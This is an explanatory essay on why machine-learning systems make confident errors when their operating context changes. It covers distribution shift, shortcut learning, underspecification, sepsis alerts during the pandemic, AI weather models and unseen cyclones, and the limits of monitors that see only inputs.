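# Unknown unknowns in AI decision-making: why a system may not notice that its operating context has changed

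## What an unknown unknown is, and what a learned system takes for granted

In machine learning, an unknown unknown is a case in which a system gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Such errors are hard to find because the usual warning sign, a low confidence score, is missing. They often occur because the system's surroundings have changed, and it keeps applying a rule that held when engineers built the system but no longer does.

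The American grocery delivery company Instacart ran into such a change in March 2020. Its customers order from local supermarkets through an app, a paid shopper collects the goods, and a machine-learning model predicts beforehand whether each item will be in the store. Instacart lists past availability among the data the model relies on, for a catalogue of roughly 950 million product listings. When the coronavirus pandemic changed what people bought, past data became less useful for predicting what would be in stock. Fortune (2020) reported that the accuracy of a measure of how many items shoppers find in a store fell from 93% to 61%. Instacart later also pointed to supply disruptions and labour shortages, which made stock levels change quickly and widened the gap between predicted and actual availability. A customer could order something the app showed as available and never receive it.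 A prediction that an item was in stock looked the same in March as it had in February. The engineers learned of the problem from the falling measure, which depends on what shoppers find on the shelves.

A system's operating context is the set of conditions its rules depend on. Instacart's data covered some of these conditions, such as which items had been in stock before. Others, such as lorries arriving on schedule and households buying a week's food at a time, matter whether or not any database records them.

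### Confident and wrong

American defense engineers were using the phrase "unknown unknowns" by the late 1960s. It became famous on 12 February 2002, when Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, answered a question about Iraq by distinguishing the gaps in knowledge that people are aware of from those they are not. CNN aired the session as *Pentagon Briefing* (2002).

In 2011 Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, gave "unknown unknowns" a precise use in machine learning, as the errors a model makes with high confidence. Their example is a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisements do not appear beside it. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any. If the firm's model classified about 95% of both hateful and harmless pages correctly, someone reading pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the model had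 passed as harmless. The usual shortcut is to have people read the pages on which the model's confidence is lowest. This finds known unknowns, cases in which the model may be wrong and reports low confidence, but it steers readers away from the confident errors. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the same routine with photographs of cats, where a person checks a picture only when the model's confidence is low.

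Attenberg and his co-authors paid people to find the confident errors. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, earned up to 50 cents for each page that the model misclassified, with higher payments for errors made with more confidence. The hate-speech model misclassified 27% of the pages they submitted, compared with 9% of a conventional sample spread evenly across confidence levels. For a second model, which detected adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors that the workers found were pages the model had marked as harmless with 100% confidence. Because the workers were paid to look for the worst failures, this share doesn't show how common such errors are in ordinary use. The errors seemed to fall into coherent areas that the model had missed altogether, rather than to be isolated oddities.

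*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) keeps this definition and links unknown unknowns to a mismatch between the data a model learns from and the cases it meets later. In the paper's example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the model may learn to use colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label every white dog a cat, with high confidence.

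Their method for finding such errors needs a person who can supply the true answer, at a cost, for a limited number of cases. It groups the cases that the model has confidently assigned to one class by similar features and similar confidence. It then samples from the groups, returning more often to those that have yielded errors while still trying the rest. The method assumes that errors clump together, as the white dogs do, and that the recorded features can distinguish the clumps. Lakkaraju and colleagues concede that if the second assumption fails, no method of this kind does better than a blind search. That limit will matter for any change of context that leaves the recorded features unchanged.

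Under both definitions, a gap in the original data is enough to create an unknown unknown, even if the world has not changed. Writers on decision-making also use the term more broadly, for a possibility that a system does not represent at all.

### What training assumes

To train a model, engineers collect examples with known answers, have it predict the answers, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to reduce its average error. They then test it on examples they had set aside. The test result is a fair forecast of later performance only if new cases come from the same statistical distribution as the examples already collected. Nothing in this procedure checks whether they do. If they don't, the test score still correctly describes how the model did on the old examples, but it may not predict how the model will do on new ones.

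It can fail without anything as dramatic as a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients admitted to intensive care between 2017 and 2019. The model had been trained on records from 2008 to 2010. With an alarm set at 10% risk, among 100 of the later patients, it missed one more of the 11 who developed sepsis than it would have in 2008 to 2010, and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. That is a modest loss after most of a decade, and staff on a busy ward could easily overlook it.

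A system's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. The system is well calibrated if, at each level of confidence, that probability matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 groceries a 93% chance of being in the store. If shoppers find about 930 of them, the model is well calibrated. If they find only 610, it is badly overconfident, even though its scores are the same. Calibration therefore depends on both the model and the context, so a model that is well calibrated in one context may not be in another.

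Even a perfectly calibrated system makes confident mistakes. Of the answers it gives with 99% confidence, about one in a hundred is wrong, and each of those errors counts as an unknown unknown under the definition above. One such error is little evidence of a problem, but more of them than the stated confidence allows would suggest one. Counting them requires the correct answers, which in many uses arrive late or never. A bank hears from the customer when it misses a fraudulent card payment, as Attenberg and colleagues point out, but a firm that approves a page of hate speech usually never finds out.

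Distribution shift is the general name for any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Write x for an input, such as a patient's readings, and y for the right answer, such as whether the patient has sepsis. Then p(x) is how often each input arrives, p(y) is how common each answer is, and p(y | x) is the chance of each answer given the input, which is what the model tries to learn. Researchers separate three kinds of shift:

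- Input shift, or covariate shift, is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. A hospital cancels routine operations, so its remaining patients are sicker, though any given set of readings means what it did before.
- Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so that the same input now has a different right answer. In an example from *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a model learns that doctors order a lactate blood test when they suspect sepsis, and then a new policy has them order it more often.
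- Prevalence shift, or label shift, is a change in p(y), while patients with a given condition look the same as before. A sepsis model moves to a ward where sepsis is rarer, and a larger share of its alarms are false.

The third kind also occurs in practice. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that the model's performance closely tracked the baseline rate of sepsis. An input can also be out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data, such as a chest X-ray given to a model trained on pictures of cats and dogs.

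In practice, it is rarely clear which kind of change has happened. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis model around the time each health system admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Between the third week before and the third week after, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. Cancelled surgeries and sicker patients could explain the higher share of patients with alerts, which would make this an input shift, with the model still working correctly. Or the new disease may have changed what the readings meant, which could make the model's rule wrong. The jump in alerts is good evidence that something changed, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the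 model's accuracy, so the count can't show which explanation is right.

Conversely, a common measure of accuracy can hold steady while the predicted probabilities drift. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals over several years. At one hospital, alerts gradually increased and false alarms became more common, even though the illnesses did not and the models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. This was probably because patients' records had come to contain more observations. The alert rate at the other hospital stayed level.

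### Whether a machine can read its context

In *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM, 2022), the computer scientist Peter Denning and the defence analyst John Arquilla doubt that a system can notice for itself that its context has changed. They begin with the expert systems of the late 1970s, which applied rules that engineers had collected from specialists. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that these programs would never match the specialists, because a person who can state a rule still cannot state how she recognises that it is relevant to the case in hand. Denning and Arquilla argue that the objection also applies to neural networks, even though these work out their own rules from examples, because training fixes those rules and retraining is too slow to help while a system is running.

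This argument rests on the claim that people share background knowledge so obvious that nobody has ever stated it, and that nobody can write unstated knowledge into a machine. A network therefore has no access to the context in which people are using it, so it "cannot detect that it is being used improperly and warn the user". The proposed remedy is to test each system thoroughly in the conditions it will meet and to leave judgements about context to people. Designers of self-driving cars act on a similar idea when they define an operating domain, the set of conditions under which they permit a system to run.

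The last step of the argument is weak because understanding a context and noticing that it has changed are different abilities, and noticing may need far less. Instacart's staff didn't need a theory of panic buying to see a number fall from 93 to 61, and a very short program could have raised the alarm. The column also gives examples of failure but no measurement of how often systems miss a change. Its description of a machine with fixed rules and nothing to consult fits an image classifier better than an agent. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions without a person directing each step, so it can at least look up today's date.

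Some version of the claim that an AI system cannot notice changes in its operating context may still be right. In the strongest version, no design can remove this blindness. In a weaker one, designers can reduce it if they collect more checked answers, use more computing or accept more false alarms. In the weakest, it is a fault of present systems that better training would fix. Which version is right may depend on the kind of change.

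People compare less favorably with AI systems than the column implies. Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment offers reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. An experienced fire commander meets both conditions in an ordinary house fire, but may not in a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding, because no earlier fire has taught the commander the relevant signs.

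Feeling confident in a judgment is not a reliable sign that it is sound. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the pieces of information fit together, whatever their quality, so weak and repetitive evidence can produce strong conviction. They say real experts can recognise when a situation fits no familiar pattern, an ability that Denning and Arquilla say machines lack. Some physicians, for example, stop to search for a diagnosis when a case looks wrong. People are much worse at telling which of their own hunches are sound. If the same difference holds for machines, a separate check on the situation should give better warning than the system's confidence in its answer. Kahneman and Klein do not test this on machines, but they say people should keep watching algorithms for changed conditions, and warn that these supervisors tend to grow less vigilant.

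### Four places where noticing can fail

A system can fail to notice a change in the world at four points between the change and a sensible response to it. For example, a supermarket's flour deliveries might stop.

1. The change may leave no trace in what the system receives. If the stock database still lists yesterday's expected delivery as complete, the inputs on the morning the shelf empties are the same as on any other morning.
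2. The trace may arrive and the confidence may not respond to it. Orders for flour triple, the model receives that figure, and it still gives flour a 95% chance of being on the shelf.
3. A separate check may miss the change or catch it late. A detector judges whether a single input is unfamiliar, while a monitor watches a stream of inputs or results for change over time. A monitor usually needs a number of failed orders before it can tell a bad morning from a new situation. The time, or the number of observations, between the change and the alarm is the detection delay.
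4. The evidence may be in plain view and nobody acts on it. An agent that manages the shop's orders reads a message that the mill has closed, and places the usual order with the mill. It is acting on a stale assumption, a belief about the context that was true, or that someone gave it as true, and that no longer holds but still guides action. What the shop needed at that moment was a fallback, the action a system takes when it should not trust its normal rule, such as holding the order and asking the manager.

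## How a change of context makes a learned rule wrong

A stopped flour delivery makes a stock prediction wrong only if the prediction depended on something the stoppage changed. Training determines what a prediction depends on, and it can use any pattern that lowers the average error on past examples, including one that correlated with the right answer only because of where or when people collected the examples. Such a pattern can work well for years. When it stops correlating with the answer, the model keeps applying the same rule, and an engineer who searches the software for a fault will find none.

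### Cues that happened to fit

*Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on machine learning in software systems, describes how image classifiers have labelled dogs in snow as wolves and failed to recognise cows on a beach. Photographs of certain animals usually have similar backgrounds, so the background predicts the animal, as colour did in the example of the cats and dogs.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the examples used for training and testing but differs from the rule the designers intended. They also cite related observations in comparative psychology and education, so the problem may affect learning in general.

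*One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises research suggesting that networks also tend to take shortcuts, learning easier features when those are enough to classify the examples correctly. A white strip along the bottom of a picture is presumably easier to learn than the shape of a muzzle. Once a network can classify almost every picture correctly from the strip, little error remains to make it learn the muzzle. Adding more photographs with the same bias won't help.

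Sometimes the wrong rule is the most accurate one for the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-lesion diagnosis network that relied heavily on surgical ink in the photographs. Doctors had drawn marks around the lesions they judged cancerous. A doctor may have known things that the picture doesn't show, so the most accurate rule for those photographs has to use the ink. In a clinic, though, the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis before anyone has drawn a mark. More training on the same pictures would only strengthen the dependence on ink. Instead, researchers have proposed collecting data from several settings and keeping the relationships that hold in all of them.

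### Equal on the test, different in use

D'Amour and colleagues focused mainly on a different situation, in which a good rule would do just as well on the data as the bad ones, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. They call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out examples from the same source. Arbitrary choices determine which model the engineers get, and the differences between the models may matter a great deal once conditions change.

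Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. A standard model describes it with two numbers: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others at the start, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D

and early case counts reveal only this difference. Take β = 0.4 with D = 5, or β = 0.3 with D = 10. Both give growth of 0.2 per day, so both fit the first weeks equally well. They part company later, when the epidemic starts to run out of people to infect. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD. That comes to about 15% for the first pair and 30% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues obtained peaks that were orders of magnitude apart from fits to identical early data, simply by changing the value of D at which the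 fitting began. More early case counts would hardly have helped, whereas a separate study of how long patients stay infectious would have.

To find out whether large neural networks have the same problem, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. The copies performed almost identically on ordinary test pictures, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

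A medical experiment in the same paper tested confidence more directly. It compared ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the random starting point of their final round of training. The training images came from four types of camera. Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on those four types but markedly different calibration on a fifth. The size of the difference is uncertain because the fifth type supplied only 287 images. Still, a hospital that had carefully checked the model's confidence on its old cameras could not have told from that check which of the two versions it had.

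Engineers can detect some of the problems caused by underspecification by comparing the answers of several copies of a model. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary pictures and 51% of pictures showing the same categories of object in unusual settings. This check requires training and running the extra copies, so engineers who run only one copy will not see the disagreement.

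### When the illness becomes rarer

A rule can also go wrong even when every cue keeps its meaning. Suppose an alarm flags 80% of the patients who have an illness and 10% of those who don't. A hospital first uses it on a ward where one patient in ten has the illness, then on a ward where one in a hundred does.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the illness | 1% have the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the illness | 100 | 10 |
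| Correct alerts | 80 | 8 |
| False alerts | 90 | 99 |
| All alerts | 170 | 107 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 7.5% |

In symbols, if p is the prevalence, s the share of cases the alarm catches and f the share of other patients it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are right is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

An alert multiplies the odds of illness by s/f, here 8, on either ward. On the first ward, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9. On the second, they rise from 1 to 99 to 8 to 99. If the alarm still displays a 47% chance of illness on the second ward, it overstates the risk about sixfold. A manager who only counted alerts would see about a third fewer and might think that fewer patients happened to be ill that month. The correction is simple arithmetic, but it requires the new prevalence, which doctors must find by establishing who is actually ill.

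Low figures like these are normal for real alarm systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model caught 62% of the sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the other stays, so 14.5% of its alerts were correct, or about six false alerts for every true one.

In practice, prevalence seldom changes alone. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared four American health systems, with the alarm at each adjusted to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the patient visits analysed involved sepsis, and 13% of alerts were right. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of visits involved sepsis, but 20% of alerts were right. Correcting for prevalence alone would have predicted a lower share of correct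 alerts in Cleveland than in Michigan. The share was higher because Cleveland's alarm wrongly flagged only 4% of visits without sepsis, compared with 17% in Michigan. More of Cleveland's cases began in the emergency department, where sepsis is probably easier to predict. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also differed, at 14 in Michigan and 35 in Cleveland.

### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

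Michigan had switched off an earlier version of this alarm, the Epic Sepsis Model, in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, presented the episode as a case of dataset shift, another name for distribution shift. The letter's explanation, which DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* repeats, is that the pandemic changed how fevers relate to bacterial sepsis. A fever that once suggested a bacterial infection could now come from the coronavirus, which would make this a concept shift.

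The alert counts from Wong and colleagues are consistent with this account but don't prove it. The share of patients who set off an alert each day was 9% in the week of the first COVID-19 admission, 15% two weeks later and 21% the week after that. Cancelled surgeries can raise that share, but they can't explain why the daily number of alerts also rose. The extra alerts must have come from patients who were sicker than usual, or from patients whom the model wrongly flagged.

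Many of them were probably very ill. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) examined 431,017 hospital stays in Massachusetts between March 2020 and November 2022. Sepsis associated with the virus occurred in 28.2% of the stays in which a patient tested positive. An alert for such a patient could be right about the sepsis and still mislead staff, since, as Wong and colleagues note, many hospitals built their response to sepsis around bacterial infection. Whether the model failed in 2020 therefore depends partly on what the hospital wanted an alert to mean. The death rate among patients with viral sepsis also fell, from 33.4% in the first quarter of the Massachusetts study to 14.9% in the last, so a model retrained on the first wave alone would later have overestimated patients' risk of death.

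Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation* reports that the first version had used antibiotics as a predictor, and suggests that this may have contributed to its poor results. This cue resembles the surgical ink, because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Engineers tuned the second version on each hospital's own past records before switching it on. The four health systems compared the two versions using AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the illness higher than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second between 0.82 and 0.92.

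That is a real improvement, and local tuning may account for part of it. But the data came from the period right after each hospital introduced the new version, so they show how well it fits a current context and give little indication of how well it will work when the context changes. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a review from September 2026, warns that strong results on a hospital's own data may reflect patterns peculiar to that site. Local tuning can teach a model to rely on such patterns.

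Some large changes in the world do not visibly worsen a model's performance. *From microbial dynamics to risk prediction* describes a model that predicts rehabilitation patients' risk of catching an infection in hospital. Its developers trained it on records from 2018 and 2019 and tested it on records from 2020 to 2025. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.71. The pandemic had transformed hospitals, but neither the infection rate nor the main predictors had changed significantly, so the conditions in which the rule was applied were much the same as before.

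Models often become less accurate when they are moved to another hospital, though the loss is usually limited. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% were less accurate on outside data. Nearly a quarter of the 86 had a serious loss, with AUROC falling by 0.1 or more.

### Weather models that had never seen a strong cyclone

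Hospital studies can rarely show what caused a failure, because so many things change at once. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They use "gray swan" to mean a weather event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain nothing like it, and they created gray swans by deleting storms from those data.

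The model was FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state, then repeats the step. It is usually trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers removed every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they prepared a full set and a set of the same reduced size that kept the strong storms. Two more sets lacked strong storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of the five sets, from different random starts, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

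Networks trained on data that included strong storms forecast these 20 storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak, and removing a random quarter of the data made little difference. The networks trained without strong storms failed. When a forecast began with a weak cyclone, they predicted that it would intensify for about a day and then almost stop, with pressure barely dropping below 980 hectopascals. By the study's definition, the pressure in a Category 5 storm falls below 970. When the forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any in training, they predicted that it would weaken.

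Hurricane Lee of 2023 shows how little warning a forecaster would have had. The researchers ran 255 forecasts for each training set, using five networks and 51 slightly different starting conditions. When the training data contained no strong storms, all 255 forecasts had Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa. Forecasters often take agreement among many runs as a sign of confidence, and here the runs agreed on a moderate storm. Comparing several copies of a network exposed the arbitrary choices in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, but it could not expose a gap that all the copies shared. The usual tests could not expose it either, because the networks trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones.

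Deleting strong cyclones from a single basin's training data harmed the forecasts much less. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still forecast that all the tested storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. The North Atlantic results were similar. What the networks learned about strong cyclones in one ocean carried over at least partly to another. Although pressure falls just as low in strong storms outside the tropics, those storms were no substitute because they draw their energy from a different process and their winds and pressures are related differently.

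The study tested one fairly old model on one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expected other AI weather models to have the same weakness, since those models learn in much the same way, but called this speculation.

### What broader training buys

Some newer models have since done well on weather that was new to a particular place. In April 2024, a storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain around Dubai in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide. The highest figure for the area in the training data was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted a peak of more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, placed the storm correctly but predicted less than 33 millimetres.

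To find out where GraphCast's success came from, the researchers briefly retrained it on data in which rainfall in similar storms elsewhere was capped at 30 millimetres, while Dubai's own records were unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 millimetres, though the winds and pressures were still right. The researchers conclude that GraphCast had learned about heavy rain from storms in other regions rather than extrapolating from Dubai's lighter ones. This evidence is weaker than the cyclone experiment because capping the rain, besides removing examples of heavy downpours, falsely teaches the network that conditions like Dubai's produce only 30 millimetres. That might have spoiled the forecast even if the model could extrapolate.

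Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI weather model underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and that the errors were larger when a record was broken by more. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) replies that these models give a single forecast, and that training pushes them towards the average of the plausible outcomes. If 38 and 42 degrees are equally likely, that average is 40. Anyone who looks only at the days that reached 42 will find the forecast two degrees too low, however good the model is.

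They therefore tested four AI systems that produce a range of forecasts, and compared them with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For heat and cold beyond the local records of 1979 to 2021, the AI systems scored better at almost every margin and forecast length. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, also found that AI did better on record heat in every region, and confirmed this with weather station measurements. But Van Velthoven and colleagues found that a system could score well on extremes and still give too much or too little total probability to a record.

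These results don't overturn the cyclone experiment. The tendency to forecast an average affects networks trained both with and without strong storms, so it can't explain the gap between them. A local temperature record is also a weaker test than a storm stronger than any in the training data, because a temperature that is unheard of in one place may be common in another. On present evidence, AI weather models can handle many conditions that are new to a region if the training data includes similar conditions elsewhere, but there is far less evidence that they can handle conditions unlike any in the training data.

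Image classifiers similarly benefit from broader training. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million pictures. BiT correctly classified 52% of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, compared with 26% for ResNet-50. On heavily pixelated pictures, the figures were 56% and 20%. The two networks differed in both size and amount of training data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each. Copies of BiT that performed almost identically on ordinary pictures still differed noticeably on some of the altered ones.

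Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the AI model FGN predicted the location of cyclones better than the European physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare from 2025. FGN still underestimated the strongest winds. The historical reconstruction used for most of its training also understates them, and later training on newer data had not removed the bias. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, published in August 2026, describes a model that overcame much of this weakness. Its developers added a dedicated cyclone database to the training data, and the model forecast storm strength better than specialised physics models. They could add this database because meteorologists already knew that the general data misrepresented cyclones and had spent decades compiling a better record.

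## Changes that leave no trace in the inputs

A cyclone stronger than any in the training data looks different from earlier ones, but some changes leave the inputs as they were and alter only the right answers. A monitor that uses only inputs cannot detect such a change.

The proof takes a few lines. Let X be the full record of inputs a system has received, in order. In world A, nothing has changed. In world B, the right answers changed last month, but the inputs keep arriving with the same frequencies and in the same patterns, so X has the same probability distribution in both worlds. A monitor is a rule that sounds an alarm for some records and stays silent for the rest. Call the records that set it off R. Then

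P(alarm in B) = P(X falls in R) = P(alarm in A)

When a change leaves no trace in the inputs, a monitor that checks only the inputs is as likely to give a false alarm as to catch the change. Engineers can make the monitor more sensitive, but if it catches the change half the time, it will also sound half the time when nothing has changed.

The result also applies to the system's answers, its confidence and any disagreement between several copies of it, because all of these are computed from X. Old training data and random numbers don't help, since they are the same in both worlds, and a larger network or more computing power doesn't help either. Someone who gave world B a 5% chance beforehand should still give it 5% after reading a million inputs, because those inputs were equally likely in both worlds. A designer who knows that such changes are common can lower the system's confidence overall,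 but can't use the inputs to lower it only when a change has happened.

### Loans before and after a shock

Suppose a lender's model uses each applicant's job, last year's income and past repayments to predict whether they will repay a loan. Of every 1,000 applicants, 200 work in hotels and restaurants, and 2% of them default. Of the other 800, 5% default. The model has learned these rates exactly, so it predicts repayment with 98% confidence for the first group and 95% for the second, and the lender approves everyone. Then tourism collapses. The same kinds of people apply, with the same jobs and the same income on last year's tax return, but 20% of the hotel and restaurant workers now default.

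| Per 1,000 applicants | Before the shock | After the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel and restaurant workers | 200 | 200 |
| Average income last year | £31,000 | £31,000 |
| Average confidence in repayment | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Predicted defaults | 44 | 44 |
| Actual defaults | 44 | 80 |
| Actual defaults among hotel and restaurant workers | 4 | 40 |

The lender can fill in all but the last two rows on the day people apply, and those rows are the same before and after the shock. Before the shock, four of 200 people defaulted, which is consistent with the model's 98% confidence in repayment. After it, 40 did, and the model had predicted repayment with 98% confidence for each of them. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag nothing, because the lender has dealt with thousands of similar waiters and receptionists. More data from before the shock would only reduce the uncertainty around the 2%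 default estimate.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, simulated such a change using data on 1.37 million real loans made through the American online lender Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. A simple model trained on the 2008 loans scored the later ones, while four measures tracked the applicants' recorded features, the model's scores, its uncertainty and its confidence. Solozobov then switched the recorded outcome, from repaid to defaulted or the reverse, for up to 25% of the loans and left the applications unchanged. None of the four measures moved in any year, and none could have, because they don't use outcomes. Solozobov presents the result as a check that the software worked as intended, so it illustrates the proof but adds no independent evidence for it.

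### Why a visible change may not reveal the damage

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied whether someone who knows exactly how the inputs have changed can work out a model's new accuracy without seeing any new outcomes. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, they proved that this is possible for an arbitrary model only if assumptions about the shift leave a single candidate for p(y | x), the chance of each answer given the input.

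The argument supposes that two candidate accounts of the new conditions both fit everything known. On a yes-or-no question, a model could give the answer that is less likely under the first account than under the second wherever the two differ. This model would make more errors if the first account were true, but the available data would be the same in either case, so no calculation from them could give the right error rate for both. Estimating accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best rule for the new conditions.

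Loans can illustrate this too. Suppose the only input is whether an applicant missed a payment in the past year. In the past, 10% of applicants defaulted. Of those who defaulted, 60% had missed a payment, compared with 20% of those who repaid, so 24% of all applicants had missed one. This year the figure is 32%. There are at least two explanations:

- If this is an input shift, a missed payment still means a 25% chance of default, as it did before. There are simply more such applicants, and the overall default rate rises to 11.6%.
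- If this is a prevalence shift, defaulters and repayers each look as they did before. The share with a missed payment can then reach 32% only if 30% of all applicants are going to default.

A model that predicts repayment for everyone is wrong 11.6% of the time in one case and 30% in the other, and the applications are consistent with both cases. Garg and colleagues give a mathematical example of this problem, in which any method that estimates the error correctly under input shift must estimate it incorrectly under prevalence shift.

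They also built an estimator that often works well. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old test cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. It then uses the share of new inputs above the same threshold as its estimate of the new accuracy. On new sets of pictures of familiar objects, the estimate was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When familiar categories included kinds of object that were missing from the training pictures, the average error was between about 7 and 18 points, depending on the dataset. For the lender above, the shock would not change the estimate. Such methods can be useful where their assumptions hold, but the inputs alone cannot confirm that they do.

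### When the order of the readings changes

One recent result seems to contradict the proof. Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, describe a method that detects changes in machines even when the data show no distribution shift. They define an unknown unknown as a situation that was absent from development and testing, and that arises from a change in the system's dynamics "without a distribution shift from normal data". A machine's dynamics are the rules by which one state leads to the next. Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023), in a paper on automated systems that people use and form part of, gave a broader definition that covered any operating scenario the designers had not accounted for. Neither definition mentions confidence, so an unknown unknown under either one need not be a confident error.

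A simple case shows how the dynamics can change while the data appear not to. Suppose a sensor's readings follow the rule

next reading = a × current reading + random noise

with the noise drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. If a = 0.9, the readings drift slowly, and neighbouring ones are alike. A fault then changes a to −0.9, and the readings start to jump from one side of zero to the other at almost every step. A chart of how often each value occurs shows the same bell curve before and after the fault, because its width depends only on a². A monitor that compares such charts misses the fault, whereas anyone who plots each reading against the one before it will see the difference at once.

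Banerjee and Gupta's method uses such relations. According to Paper Notes' *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, an apparently machine-written summary of their work, the method fits a small set of equations to each stretch of readings, learns the range of coefficients found in normal operation, and raises an alarm when the coefficients for a new stretch fall outside that range. In the summary, "no distribution shift" refers to the readings without regard to their order.

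The method is consistent with the proof, which applies only when the whole record of inputs, including their order, has the same distribution in both worlds. Here the order has changed, and Banerjee and Gupta use that information, which many existing monitors discard. If a fault left even the order of the readings statistically unchanged, their method would miss it too.

The researchers built eight benchmarks to test the method. In each, ordinary anomalies, which look different from normal data, appear in both the training and test data, while unknown unknowns appear only in the test data. Paper Notes lists six simulated benchmarks, involving drones, other aircraft and insulin delivery, and two built from real recordings, one of a blocked drug-delivery tube and one of epileptic seizures. The new method beat the existing methods on all eight benchmarks and on six other real-world datasets.

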